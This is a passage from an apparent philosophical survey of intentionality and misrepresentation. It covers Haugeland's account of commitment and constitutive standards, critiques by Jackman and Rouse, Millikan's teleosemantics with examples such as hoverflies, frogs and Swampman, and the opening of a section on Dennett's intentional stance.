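Science has the same structure. In the interview, Haugeland tells Pagondiotis that science differs from superstition because scientists put their claims at risk. They have a refined experimental practice, which corresponds to the mundane skills, and a body of laws that only some conceivable results would fit. The results may therefore conflict with one another or with the laws. Haugeland says that astrology is less credible because it doesn't take this risk. If an astrologer can reconcile the same horoscope with a good, bad or uneventful week, there is almost no excluded zone.

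Haugeland applies his account to ordinary things, such as tables and stones, as well as to laboratories. If something seemed to pop in and out of existence, to change its properties for no apparent reason, or to look different to every observer, people would normally conclude that it wasn't real. These standards for being a thing are so familiar that hardly anyone notices them, but they still rule out a great deal.

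For Haugeland, an objective phenomenon is accessible, authoritative and autonomous. It is accessible if people's skills can reach it, even indirectly. It is authoritative if it determines whether what they say about it is right. It is autonomous if what it is doesn't depend on what they properly say about it. Water meets all three conditions. A village's greeting is accessible to the villagers and authoritative over each of them, but it isn't autonomous, because it is whatever they collectively take it to be. An undetectable spirit might be autonomous, but it couldn't settle which of two conflicting descriptions of it was right.

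A butterfly's poison is as autonomous as anything could be. But Haugeland would deny that the poison has authority over the bird, because the bird's responses can't conflict with one another.

### Commitment and responsibility

When the walker saw a cow where she had seen a deer, she could instead have shrugged and concluded that deer turn into cows at short range. If she made a habit of this, no finding would ever count against another. Haugeland says that if people revise their skills at the first sign of trouble, all their testing is "a farce".

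So the theory requires a commitment to the standards, which Haugeland describes as both resilient and resolute. It is resilient in that a person doesn't abandon a standard just because a few findings conflict with it, and resolute in that they don't tolerate the conflict, but try to find out what went wrong and correct it. If every attempt fails, the only honest course is to give up the practice to which the standard belongs.

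In Haugeland's sense, a committed chess player insists on legal positions because without them there is no game, and if she stops insisting, she is no longer playing. This kind of commitment is not a promise to other people. A player who follows the rules only because his club would expel him for cheating might move a bishop illegally when playing alone, so he is not committed to chess.

Commitment is not just another belief either. In his posthumous essay *Two Dogmas of Rationalism*, Haugeland criticises "cognitivism", the assumption that the mind is only the rational intellect, and complains that rationalists overlook the importance of love, integrity and commitment. If commitment were only a belief that bishops keep to one colour, a chess player could hold it and still be indifferent when a bishop broke the rule. Haugeland needs to explain why the breach matters to her, and he doesn't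 think more beliefs would explain it.

Two episodes from the history of astronomy illustrate what he has in mind. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, looked for an unknown planet that might be pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. Later they found a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and again looked for an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. In 1915, Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity that replaced Newton's.

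The search for Neptune shows what Haugeland calls ordinary responsibility, which is "giving a damn" about whether theory and observation agree. An astronomer who saw that Uranus was not where theory predicted and simply recorded the fact would have good data but would lack this concern, which is essential to science. Haugeland thinks ordinary responsibility drives most research and usually succeeds. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, called this kind of work problem-solving.

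Sometimes the problems remain after great effort, as they did with Mercury. Kuhn called this a crisis, and Haugeland compares it to what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called anxiety. Haugeland thinks it requires a deeper kind of responsibility, which he calls authentic. People with authentic responsibility face the possibility that they will have to give up the whole framework they have been working in. They don't have to give it up at any particular moment, and the astronomers who looked for Vulcan were right to look. But those astronomers had to be able to recognise that the search might fail because no additional planet could solve the problem.

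Haugeland developed this idea in "Truth and Finitude" (2000), an essay on Heidegger. Heidegger wrote about living in the face of death, and Haugeland takes this death to be the collapse of a whole way of making sense of things. Most readers assume Heidegger meant each person's own death. In Haugeland's reading, to live resolutely in the face of death is to stay seriously committed to one's way of making sense of things while being prepared to give it up.

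Haugeland's test for aboutness requires more than caring whether theory and observation agree, because people who will never give up a theory can always restore agreement. If a planet strays from its predicted path, they can posit an invisible companion, and then another for each discrepancy that remains. No matter how diligently they worked, they could no longer learn from the planets that they were wrong about gravity. By that test, their theory would then have stopped being about gravity in the way it was meant to be.

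Haugeland's *Authentic intentionality* (2002) applies these requirements to computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Thinking requires aboutness, so computationalists must explain how computation comes to be about anything. Their explanation has to meet a high standard, because Haugeland holds that thinkers must understand themselves as answerable to the things they think about, work to maintain the shared understanding they rely on, and be critical enough of that understanding to reject it if necessary.

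In the interview, Haugeland says that authentic responsibility is a prerequisite "at least sometimes and in some people", so he doesn't require everybody to live through a scientific revolution. A chemistry student can presumably think about water without ever having doubted the periodic table. Whether even this weaker condition is too strong is a separate question, which also arises for infants and animals.

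The phrase "shared understanding" also shows that the community still matters in Haugeland's account. Huemer gives it a larger role. He agrees that following a rule takes resilience, but argues that only social creatures can do it, because they have to keep adjusting their behaviour to one another's. Speakers constantly meet cases that no rule covers, and a language survives because they settle these cases in roughly the same way. Haugeland can accept this, because he argued that agreement isn't sufficient for getting water right. It could still be true that nobody would have the skills to investigate water without growing up among people who agreed about a great many things.

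### Whether a constitutive standard can be false

Jackman accepts much of this theory but thinks it makes constitutive standards too safe from error. Findings can be wrong because other findings, together with a standard, can count against them. In Haugeland's account, nothing similar can show that the standard itself is false. If people can't make their findings fit it, they discover only that it is unworkable and change the game.

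Jackman compares this to Henri Poincaré's view that the axioms of geometry define what points and lines are, so nobody can discover that points and lines fail to obey them. That seems sensible for chess. Nobody ever discovered that bishops really move along the ranks and that players had been moving them wrongly. But it is harder to accept for objects that nobody invented.

Jackman borrows an example from Hilary Putnam. Suppose that people treat being an animal as part of what it is to be a cat, and then discover that all the things they call cats have always been robots. On Haugeland's account, the standard for cats has failed, so there are no cats. Jackman thinks that people should say instead that cats have turned out to be robots. They would still be feeding the same creatures every morning, and they would have learned something surprising about them. Similarly, when botanists found that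 lilies don't form a natural kind, nobody concluded that there had never been any lilies.

Haugeland writes that objects can resist a whole set of standards, even if in doing so they "annihilate themselves as what they are". Jackman points out that this seems to imply that the objects existed until somebody discovered that they couldn't. Haugeland's view also leads him to agree with Kuhn's remark that scientists with competing paradigms work in different worlds. But Aristotle's physics failed, so by Haugeland's account there was no Aristotelian world to disclose. It would follow that Aristotelians lived in our world but talked about nothing in it. Jackman reasonably finds this hard to believe of people who seemed able to recognize a falling stone.

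This objection matters because many great scientific discoveries concern what Haugeland would call standards. If the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's is only a change of game, then nobody found out that Newton was wrong about gravity, which is the sort of error Haugeland wanted to explain.

Haugeland has a partial reply. He says that constitutive skills are not immune to revision, and he regards a workable set of standards as an achievement that the world can undo. People can't sustain a standard just by agreeing to keep it. A framework that collapses because the things it rules out keep occurring has failed a test, whether or not we call it false. He could add that judging something false always requires a standard, so people who tried to judge all their standards at once would have no standard left to judge them by.

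He could also deny that "cats are animals" is a constitutive standard. Perhaps the relevant standards apply to physical things in general, such as that they persist and have fairly stable properties. Robot cats would meet those standards, so people could discover within the domain of things that cats are robots. This seems the best way to handle the cat and lily examples, but Jackman replies that if something kept popping in and out of existence and affecting its surroundings, people might decide they had been wrong about what things can do. Similarly, Einstein might have put action at a distance in the excluded zone for physical objects, but physicists could still conclude that they had found it.

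Jackman prefers to treat the standards as fallible too. On this holistic view, people can hold some standards fixed while they test others, but no standard is permanently exempt from revision. This doesn't mean that everything is open to revision as soon as a problem appears. The walker can still insist that deer don't turn into cows, because she has excellent evidence that they don't.

Haugeland could accept this correction with little change to his view. His account requires people to hold some standards firm whenever they test a finding, but those standards can themselves be true or false. The contrast with the bird would still hold, since the bird has no standards of this kind, fallible or otherwise. He would have to give up the claim that changing a standard always changes the game, but giving it up helps if we want to say that Aristotle and Galileo disagreed about the same stones.

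Jackman raises a related problem about beliefs. Haugeland treats rationality as the constitutive standard for beliefs, much as the rules of chess are for chess positions. Strictly speaking, an irrational set of beliefs should then be as impossible as an illegal move. But almost everyone's beliefs contain some inconsistencies, and people often criticise one another for being irrational.

The best reply is probably to weaken the standard. Two club players who notice an illegal move usually take it back and carry on, and it would be pedantic to say they were never playing chess. Similarly, the standard for beliefs might require only that people sort out the contradictions they notice. This fits Haugeland's emphasis on commitment, though not his strict use of "possible".

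### Whether games and customs are so different from science

While Jackman thinks Haugeland makes scientific standards too much like the rules of games, Joseph Rouse argues that games and social customs are more like science than Haugeland allows. If Rouse is right, the argument against social accounts of aboutness is in doubt, because it assumes that a community can't be wrong about its own customs.

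Rouse's example of a game is chess. Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, thought that memorising opening moves had spoiled chess, and proposed shuffling the pieces behind the pawns at the start of each game. His complaint was partly empirical, because nobody could have predicted from the rules alone what would happen when talented people studied the same starting position for generations. So a game can fail in ways that its players neither intend nor control.

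Haugeland already accepts part of this, since he says that finding a playable game involves some discovery about the world. But he can distinguish the two kinds of failure. If Fischer was right, chess had become tedious for its best players, but the bishops still kept to their colours and nothing had turned up in the excluded zone. Astronomers studying Mercury's orbit, by contrast, found the planet in a place that Newton's theory ruled out.

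This reply works only if we can separate the standards of a game from its point. Someone might object that chess is supposed to be a contest of skill at the board, and that a version decided by memory no longer meets that standard. If so, something the standard excludes has in fact happened. Haugeland could agree and treat this as another case of his theory, but he would have to admit that a practice people invented can be as vulnerable to the facts as one they did not invent.

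Rouse's other example is which side of the road to drive on. He argues that communities can be wrong about their own norms even here, where the norm looks like a pure convention. Sweden's history suggests how. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking harder. The government then moved everyone to the right in a single night, even though voters had rejected the change by a large majority in 1955. It had good reasons to do so, and they didn't depend on what most Swedes thought.

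Haugeland's best reply is that the Swedes were right about which side was correct. On the day before the change, the left was the correct side, and a driver who moved to the right would have caused an accident. At most, the Swedes were wrong about whether their convention was a good one. People who thought water was an element made a different kind of mistake, since no change in the law could have made them right.

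That distinction is fair, but it doesn't refute Rouse's point. The purpose of driving on one side is to let people travel without hitting one another, and a country's residents can't make their arrangement serve that purpose just by agreeing that it does. If the norm includes its purpose, everyone can follow the usual practice and still fall short of the norm. Haugeland's argument therefore works against accounts on which a community's present agreement settles what is correct, but it is much less effective against an account like Rouse's, on which a community can collectively get its own norms wrong.

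## The case that natural selection supplies a real standard of correctness

Haugeland and the American philosopher Ruth Millikan agree that a whole community can be wrong about water. Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) compares speaking truly to succeeding at jackstraws, a game in which players try to lift one straw from a pile without moving the others. Whether a player succeeds doesn't depend on what the other players think, and a player who keeps failing won't get better by studying the rules. But Haugeland thinks only people committed to a standard can be wrong in this way, while Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics, thinks natural selection can supply the standard. Her first example is the hoverfly.

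### What a proper function is

A proper function is, roughly, an effect that explains why the thing that has it exists. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, says that a thing must meet one of two conditions to have F as a proper function, and that meeting one of them is nearly enough:

- The thing is a copy of earlier things, or a copy of a copy. The earlier things did F, partly because of the features that the copying preserved, and the thing exists because they did F.
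- The thing is the product of a device that has F as its own function and that normally does F, in the circumstances, by producing something of this kind.

A heart counts as a copy of our ancestors' hearts. Those hearts pumped blood, which kept our ancestors alive long enough to have children with hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function because it didn't help them get copied.

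In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) uses the chameleon to illustrate the condition about products. A chameleon on an unusual branch may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been. The colour still has the function of matching the branch, even though it is not a copy of anything, because selection favoured the mechanism for matching skin to whatever background the chameleon is on. Millikan calls such functions "derived", and they allow the theory to cover new signals and thoughts. For example, a bee can dance to direct other bees to a spot that no bee has ever danced about.

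Because the definition is historical, a thing can have a function that it hardly ever performs, which a definition based on average behavior would miss. A sperm's tail has the function of getting the sperm to an egg. Almost all sperm die without reaching one, but sperm have tails today because tails got a few earlier sperm there.

A thing can also have a function it cannot perform. Under Robert Cummins's rival account, a part's function is what it contributes to the workings of a larger system. Millikan thinks this is a good account of what scientists mean when they say something functions *as* a pump. But a badly diseased heart doesn't function as a pump, and we still say it is for pumping. Cummins's account arguably also gives clouds the function of making rain in the water cycle, although clouds aren't for anything.

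We can also use a mechanism's history to define normal conditions without circularity, which the causal account of the walker's state couldn't do. Millikan defines them, roughly, as the conditions in which the mechanism's forerunners did the things that got them copied. Average conditions wouldn't work as a definition. Millikan imagines that someone throws every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. The average mouse is now in a vacuum, so the main thing Amos is disposed to do under "normal" conditions is explode.

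According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories regard functional norms as descriptive, so the norms place no obligation on hearts or mice. To say that a heart is supposed to pump is to state a fact about its past, even if the heart fails to pump now.

### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan uses proper functions to solve a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 plus 57. Given what she means by "plus", the right answer seems to be 125. But her past sums also fit another operation, "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The puzzle is what makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus. Any instructions she gave herself would need interpreting, just as the butterfly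 collector's assistant would need a rule for using her colour chart. Her dispositions don't settle it either, because people are disposed to make mistakes when they add. Kripke concluded that there is no fact about what she meant.

Like Haugeland, Millikan thinks the regress must stop at some basic kind of compliance. She proposes that this compliance consists in fulfilling a biological purpose that the creature doesn't represent to itself. Her example is the male hoverfly.

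Male hoverflies spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to chase any female that passes. The biologists Collett and Land worked out how they do it. A male doesn't track the female by turning towards her. He turns by an amount that depends on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving there, and then accelerates in a straight line to intercept her. Females are all about the same size, so he first detects them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. The geometry then gives the turn he needs to make:

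turn = (angle of the image off centre) − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, the turn is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 degrees, or 130 degrees in the opposite direction.

Millikan calls this the "proximal" rule because it concerns a spot on the retina. The male presumably doesn't calculate anything. His nervous system conforms to the rule, and he has that nervous system because conforming got his ancestors to females. He therefore also has the purpose of conforming to a "distal" rule, which is to catch any female he sees. He conforms to the distal rule much less reliably. A healthy male reliably gets the turn right, but the wind may blow him off course, or the spot may be a pebble.

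Other rules fit the male hoverfly's behaviour better than "catch females" does. For example, he very reliably complies with "dart after anything that makes a spot of about half a degree on your retina", which leads him to chase pebbles and distant birds. But only the chases that ended with a female produced more hoverflies, so Millikan says that he is supposed to catch females.

Suppose that, because of a limitation of their eyes, no healthy male hoverfly reacts when an image moves clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The rule "turn by the formula, except in that range, where you do nothing" then describes exactly what healthy males do. Millikan calls this the "quoverfly" rule and denies that it is the one they are supposed to follow. Doing nothing in that range never helped an ancestor to mate, so the exception plays no part in explaining why males have the mechanism. Similarly,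 a fur-lined red coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is red.

The blind spot gives Millikan a good reply to Haugeland's point about the striped butterflies. As Mann and Pain report, Haugeland allowed that a biologist might call the birds' response to stripes a "general design limitation", but he denied that a whole species could be wrong generation after generation. The hoverflies with the blind spot are a whole species of healthy animals, yet they all fail to do the same thing. So correct behaviour, by biological standards, need not be what normal members of the species do. That undermines Haugeland's claim that a bird's response can mean only whatever elicits it in normal birds.

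Millikan admits she assumes that some properties are natural and others artificial. Without that assumption, we could call the quoverfly rule the simple one and the hoverfly rule the complicated one. Haugeland can't easily object to this assumption, because the walker who insists that deer don't turn into cows also assumes there are natural ways to classify animals. But a male hoverfly that sits still while a female passes has only failed to do something. He hasn't got anything wrong *about* her, and Millikan needs signals to explain how a creature could get something wrong in that sense.

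### What the user of a signal needs

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes them run into the trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Suppose we try to find out what the eagle call means by recording what makes monkeys give it, and we find that most of the calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. A causal theory seems to imply that the call means "eagle, cloud or aeroplane".

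In Millikan's kind of teleosemantics, the call's meaning depends on what the monkeys that hear it do, not on what makes monkeys give it. Looking up helps the hearers only if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle", and all the calls prompted by clouds are false. Papineau points out that selection could easily produce monkeys that are usually wrong. A false alarm wastes a glance, but missing an eagle may be fatal, so monkeys do better to call at the slightest sign of one. The false alarms are a side effect of having the call, not its function, just as most sperm die even though their function is to fertilize an egg.

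Papineau also states the theory generally. Suppose the user of a signal R responds with behaviour B, and the user's function is to bring about some end E. Then R means C, the condition that would ensure that B brings about E. For the eagle call, B is looking up, E is not getting caught, and C is the presence of an eagle. The producer and the user can also be parts of one animal. A monkey's visual system may produce a brain state that its motor system uses, and we can work out what that state is about by the same reasoning.

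Mann and Pain think many critics miss what is distinctive about Millikan's theory. It starts with the job of the signal's user, which evolved together with the producer, so it doesn't matter how poor the actual correlation is between the signal and what it represents. A signal can even be true by accident, as when a monkey gives the eagle call for no good reason just as an eagle arrives. The critics take teleosemantics to start with a natural correlation, such as the one between a tree's rings and its age, and then to add that the signal has the function of correlating. They reasonably doubt that this addition could turn a correlation into something true or false.

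In Haugeland's bird, the detector produces a signal and the mechanism that steers the bird uses it. Turning away from a butterfly helped the bird's ancestors only when the butterfly was poisonous. So the signal means "poisonous", and a bird that turns away from a harmless yellow butterfly in good light is wrong about it, even though nothing in the bird has malfunctioned. Millikan writes that "all biological devices are fallible devices, even when normal and healthy."

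She therefore denies premise 5 of Haugeland's argument, specifically its claim that biological rules distinguish only proper working from malfunction. On her view, they also distinguish a signal that corresponds to what its user needs from one that doesn't, even when the producer and the user are both working properly. She can accept the other premises, and her account of the bird relies on premise 6, that a mechanism can work properly and still deliver a falsehood.

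Part of the disagreement is about the word "normal". Haugeland calls the bird's conditions normal because the bird is healthy and there is plenty of light. For Millikan, the relevant conditions include everything the steering mechanism needed to do its job in the past, including poison in the butterfly. By her definition, a harmless yellow butterfly is an abnormal circumstance even in good light. This seems a fair use of the historical definition, and it assumes nothing about truth.

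Millikan's theory also covers a bird that falls ill from an infection just after eating a harmless orange butterfly and avoids orange ones from then on. Her own example is the rat. John Garcia showed that a rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will later refuse anything that tastes the same, though it won't avoid the nesting material it was carrying at the time. Suppose a rat eats soap and then falls ill from an infection. It has learned exactly as rats are supposed to learn, and it now has a derived purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap. But the learning mechanism exists to keep rats away from poison, and avoiding soap may not help it do that. So there is a standard by which the rat's lesson is mistaken. Haugeland would point out that the rat can't discover this, and Millikan would reply that it can be wrong even so.

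### The frog, the toad and the pellet

The theory looks less secure when its defenders try to say exactly what a simple signal means. Their favourite example is the frog, which snaps its tongue at almost any small dark thing that moves past.

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves while they moved objects in front of the eye. One type of fibre responded strongly to a small dark object moving across its part of the visual field. It didn't respond to changes in lighting or to a large colour photograph of a frog's habitat moving across the field. It responded when a fly-sized spot moved over the photograph, but not when the spot and the photograph moved together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

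Jörg-Peter Ewert later studied prey-catching in toads. He put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved cardboard shapes around it, and counted how often the toad turned towards them. When a thin strip moved lengthwise, as a worm does, the toad turned more often the longer the strip was, up to a limit. When he stood the same strip on end and moved it sideways, the toad turned less often as the strip got longer, and eventually ignored it. Ewert also found cells in the toad's midbrain whose firing rate varied with the shape and movement of the cardboard in much the same way. After damage to a neighbouring brain region, toads tried to catch almost anything that moved, including large objects that a healthy toad would avoid.

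We know a good deal from these experiments about what triggers the signal and what it does. We still have to decide whether healthy toads that try to eat cardboard are making a mistake about food or responding correctly to a certain shape in motion. Defenders of teleosemantics have given at least three answers. Millikan says the frog's signal means "frog food", since snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. Papineau says it means "flying insect". Karen Neander, who thinks the job of the sensory system matters more than the needs of the system that uses its signals, says it means "small, dark, moving thing". Her answer for the toad would mention the wormlike shape.

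| What the animal does | "food" | "flying insect" | "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy frog snaps at a nourishing fly | right | right | right |
| Healthy frog snaps at a fly with no food value | wrong | right | right |
| Healthy frog snaps at a flicked pellet | wrong | wrong | right |
| Brain-damaged frog snaps at a large moving hand | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Neander's answer fits the way scientists explain vision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and Peter Schulte argue that in standard theories of perception the brain represents an object's visible features before any invisible ones, whereas Millikan's theory can imply that a frog perceives only the invisible property of being food. Ewert's results give them some support. A strip of cardboard has the same food value whichever way it moves, so "food" doesn't help explain why the toad turns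 towards it when it moves one way but not the other.

Millikan replies that we have to distinguish what a signal represents from what causes it. Nourishment is invisible, so it can't cause a tortoise to see anything, but the tortoise's signal may still represent which way to go for food.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to show that this reply has an unwelcome consequence. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state in response to red. These kimu climb hills at dawn to see red things such as the sunrise, and so they escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley below. The trait spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "no snorf here", and nothing in a kimu represents red. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run to it, and a kimu that had never met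 a snorf would probably not recognise one.

Papineau thinks we find this absurd because we imagine the kimu with eyes like ours. If their response to red also helped them find apples and avoid blood, then only the presence of red would make all of these behaviours succeed, and the state would mean "red". If it only helps them avoid the snorf, "no snorf here" is not such a strange reading. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the more uses a signal has, the less room there is to argue about what it means.

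The frog's signal has only one use. David Ingle removed half of the visual midbrain in some frogs and let the nerve from the eye grow back to the wrong side. These frogs snapped at the mirror image of the prey's position but still steered correctly around barriers. So frogs seem to have separate visual channels for separate tasks, rather than a general stock of information they can use for any purpose.

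This makes it hard to explain why the signal should mean "flying insect" and not "something that will fill my stomach" or "source of nutrients". A caught insect does the frog no good unless the frog swallows and digests it. Papineau once concluded that the signal's content was indeterminate. He later changed his mind because of Neander's idea that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart helps to get oxygen round the body, but its specific function is to pump, so it has still done its job if the lungs fail. The signal belongs to the system that catches prey, which has likewise done its job once the frog has caught an insect, whatever happens in the stomach.

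Papineau's argument rules out "stomach filler", and it also helps with some odd results of Millikan's theory. Critics have said that her theory makes the signal mean "food that isn't infected, with no crow standing by", since infected flies and nearby crows also prevented frogs from benefiting. But Papineau's argument doesn't rule out "small, dark, moving thing". Neander reached that answer using the same idea of specific functions, because she held that a trait in a healthy animal can't malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. On that assumption, a healthy frog doesn't misrepresent a passing speck of mud. Papineau thinks the assumption is mistaken. It also brings Neander surprisingly close to Haugeland's view of the healthy bird.

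Fred Dretske, another early defender of teleosemantics, faced a similar problem with an even simpler creature. He held that a signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it indicates a condition only if, in the right circumstances, it never occurs without that condition. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them down along the earth's magnetic field to mud without oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. Their evolutionary history fits either the reading that their magnets misrepresented where the oxygen is or the reading that they correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field.

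Dretske proposed that an animal's internal signal can represent something definite only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then no fixed list of triggers could be what the signal means. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the animal dies and stops learning. The proposal also implies that inborn perception has no definite content. Dretske later limited the requirement to the kind of content that explains behaviour.

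Millikan, Neander and Papineau agree about what frogs do and how frogs evolved, but they disagree about what the signal means. Haugeland's side could say that this confirms the butterfly argument. But Haugeland needs "small, dark, moving thing" to be as well supported a reading as "food" and "flying insect". If history left open only the last two, a healthy frog that snapped at a pellet would be wrong on either reading, and that would be enough to refute premise 5.

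Neander identifies what the detector is for, and Millikan identifies what the system using the detector needs. Biologists have reasons to be interested in both. If both are legitimate, biology does supply standards of correctness, but more than one. The healthy frog is then wrong about the pellet by one standard and right by the other, and which verdict we give depends on what we are trying to explain. Haugeland's premise 1 requires that the frog be wrong regardless of what an observer chooses to say. So for simple animals, the best hope for teleosemantics is to show that the needs of the system using the detector take priority. The main argument for this is that only those needs explain why the signal is worth having.

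### Swampman

Another objection is that the content of a thought doesn't depend on history. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules there form, by coincidence, an exact copy of him. The copy walks off, avoids the trees and talks just as he does. On Millikan's definition, nothing in it has a function, because nothing in it is a copy in her sense or the product of anything with a function. If content depends on functions, its thoughts are about nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this problem was the main reason the author's naturalistic colleagues did not accept teleosemantics.

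Millikan accepts the consequence. She says that such a double's heart isn't for pumping blood and compares it to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. The creature, she says, "falls under no norms". If its eye clouded over, we would want to call the eye defective, but nothing in the creature's past would have given the eye the function of seeing.

Papineau offers a less drastic reply. He presents teleosemantics as a discovery about what actual thinkers have in common, so an imaginary thinker without a history is no objection to it. In the same way, imagining a world where a different liquid fills the lakes doesn't refute the chemists' discovery that water is H₂O. He admits that if Swampman really existed, teleosemantics would be false. Millikan does not want to rest her case wholly on the improbability of such an accident.

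Some critics ask why we shouldn't leave history out, since what matters about a belief is how it guides action now. Papineau compares them to someone who says that a watch need only show the time, whether or not anyone designed it to. We could talk that way, but all actual watches have designers, and we can't easily work out what the parts do without asking what they are for. History is therefore useful for understanding how a mind works, but someone could accept this and still deny that history gives the mind's states their content.

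A more ordinary case is harder to dismiss as fantasy, because every inherited signalling mechanism must have had a first owner. Suppose the first bird with a yellow detector got it by mutation and lived longer because it avoided yellow butterflies. No earlier detector had done anything that explained why this one existed, so on Millikan's definition its signal meant nothing, although the same signal in its distant descendants meant "poisonous". A defender can plausibly reply that functions emerge gradually, as species do. But Papineau also says that we attribute content to explain why behaviour succeeds, and poison in the butterflies explains the first bird's success as well as it explains its descendants'.

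None of this helps Haugeland much. Even if we ignore history and say that a signal means whatever must be true now for the behaviour it causes to succeed, the first bird is still wrong about harmless yellow butterflies.

### Whether "correct" only means "useful"

The hardest objection for teleosemantics to answer is that what it calls correctness is only usefulness. It counts the bird's signal as correct if the butterfly is one that the bird benefits from avoiding. Toribio raises this objection even though she agrees that the bird misrepresents the butterfly. She contrasts the bird with Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis, but he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. His assertion would be false even if he never had anything to do with St. Louis. We can also ask him for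 his reasons and tell him that he should have done better.

The simplest form of the objection confuses the condition for success with success itself. In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens to find a pool on the way. Its behaviour succeeds, but its belief is false and doesn't do its job, which is to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. So teleosemantics can distinguish truth from success.

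A harder case for the theory is a belief that is useful *because* it is false. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that most people overrate their social standing and that selection favoured this because it makes them more enterprising. He replies that such a belief would have two functions, to keep people's spirits up and to guide them in getting whatever they want. If someone enters a popularity contest to win $100 because she overrates her popularity, the belief may cheer her up, but it won't get her the money. Papineau ties the belief's content to its guiding function, which it performs only if it is true. This is reasonable, since a belief with only the cheering function would be more like a good mood.

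The critic can still object that truth, on this view, depends on what would make some behaviour succeed, and that Joe's belief about St. Louis is not tied to any behaviour. The best answer is that one belief can serve many desires. A belief that there is water in the stream can guide a monkey that wants to drink, to bathe or to keep its feet dry. These plans would succeed in different ways, but all of them rely on there being water in the stream. Human beliefs have many more possible uses, and people build them out of concepts that they also use in other beliefs. Joe may never act on his belief about St. Louis, but it would mislead him in any plan that depended on the size of the city, so its truth depends on St. Louis and not on any one plan.

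This largely explains how Joe's belief can be false, but not why he is accountable for the error. Haugeland would say that Joe is committed to keeping his findings consistent and that the bird is not. Mann and Pain reply that nothing Haugeland says rules out explaining commitment itself in terms of proper functions, especially as functions can also come from learning and cultural evolution. They are right that he doesn't rule it out, but pointing out that such an explanation may be possible doesn't show how it could work.

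Natural selection might partly explain why an animal would notice contradictions in its beliefs and try to resolve them. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so an animal with this habit would act on fewer false beliefs. But Haugeland's astronomers kept working on small discrepancies in Mercury's orbit even though ignoring them would have done them no harm. A defender of the selection account could reply that a general habit often operates where it brings no benefit, as the hoverfly's does when it chases a pebble. Haugeland would probably object that this treats the astronomers' persistence as a side effect, when it is what makes their work an attempt to find out about Mercury. Even if he is right about the astronomers, he would still need to show that a bird with no such habit can't be wrong about a butterfly.

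## Dennett's case that there is no deeper fact, and Searle's that there is

Millikan, Neander and Papineau disagree about what a frog's signal means, but each defends one answer. Daniel Dennett thinks that when several answers fit the evidence equally well, none of them is the right one, and that the same is true of human thoughts. John Searle thinks a person's thoughts mean what they do whether or not anyone interprets them.

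### The intentional stance

Dennett introduced his method of interpretation in a 1970s paper, "Intentional Systems". *The Intentional Stance*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, explains it with a chess computer. We could try to predict the computer's next move from the electronics of its circuits, which is the physical stance. We could assume it works as its makers intended and trace its program, which is the design stance. Or we could take the intentional stance and ask what move would make sense for a player who wants to win.

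Only the intentional stance is quick enough to help an opponent, but it is also the riskiest. The design stance fails if a component has burnt out, and the intentional stance fails both then and when the program plays badly. We accept the risk because, as the London Review of Books review of Dennett explains, none of the other stances would work so well. Dennett holds that having beliefs consists only in being successfully predicted in this way.

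In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) objects to any theory that leaves the difference between minds and other things "in the eye of the beholder", because people could then treat hurricanes as having minds and their neighbours as having none. He was arguing against the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that thermostats have beliefs, but the objection applies to Dennett too.

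Dennett has a good answer to part of it. A forecaster who assumed that a hurricane wanted to reach Florida would do worse than one who measured the winds, and anyone who treated her neighbours as mindless could not predict where they would be on Monday morning. Whether the stance works is therefore not up to the observer who chooses to try it. Observers do have some freedom when two different sets of beliefs would predict the same behaviour, and Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error and Intentionality" (1987) is about such cases.

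### The coin detector's first day in Panama

The essay grew out of a discussion in 1985. Dennett suggested that he and some other philosophers start with a simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a slug. Jerry Fodor, who thinks of the mind as a kind of computer, replied that the case was irrelevant. He said Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett was surprised because he had assumed that Fodor was on his side against Searle.

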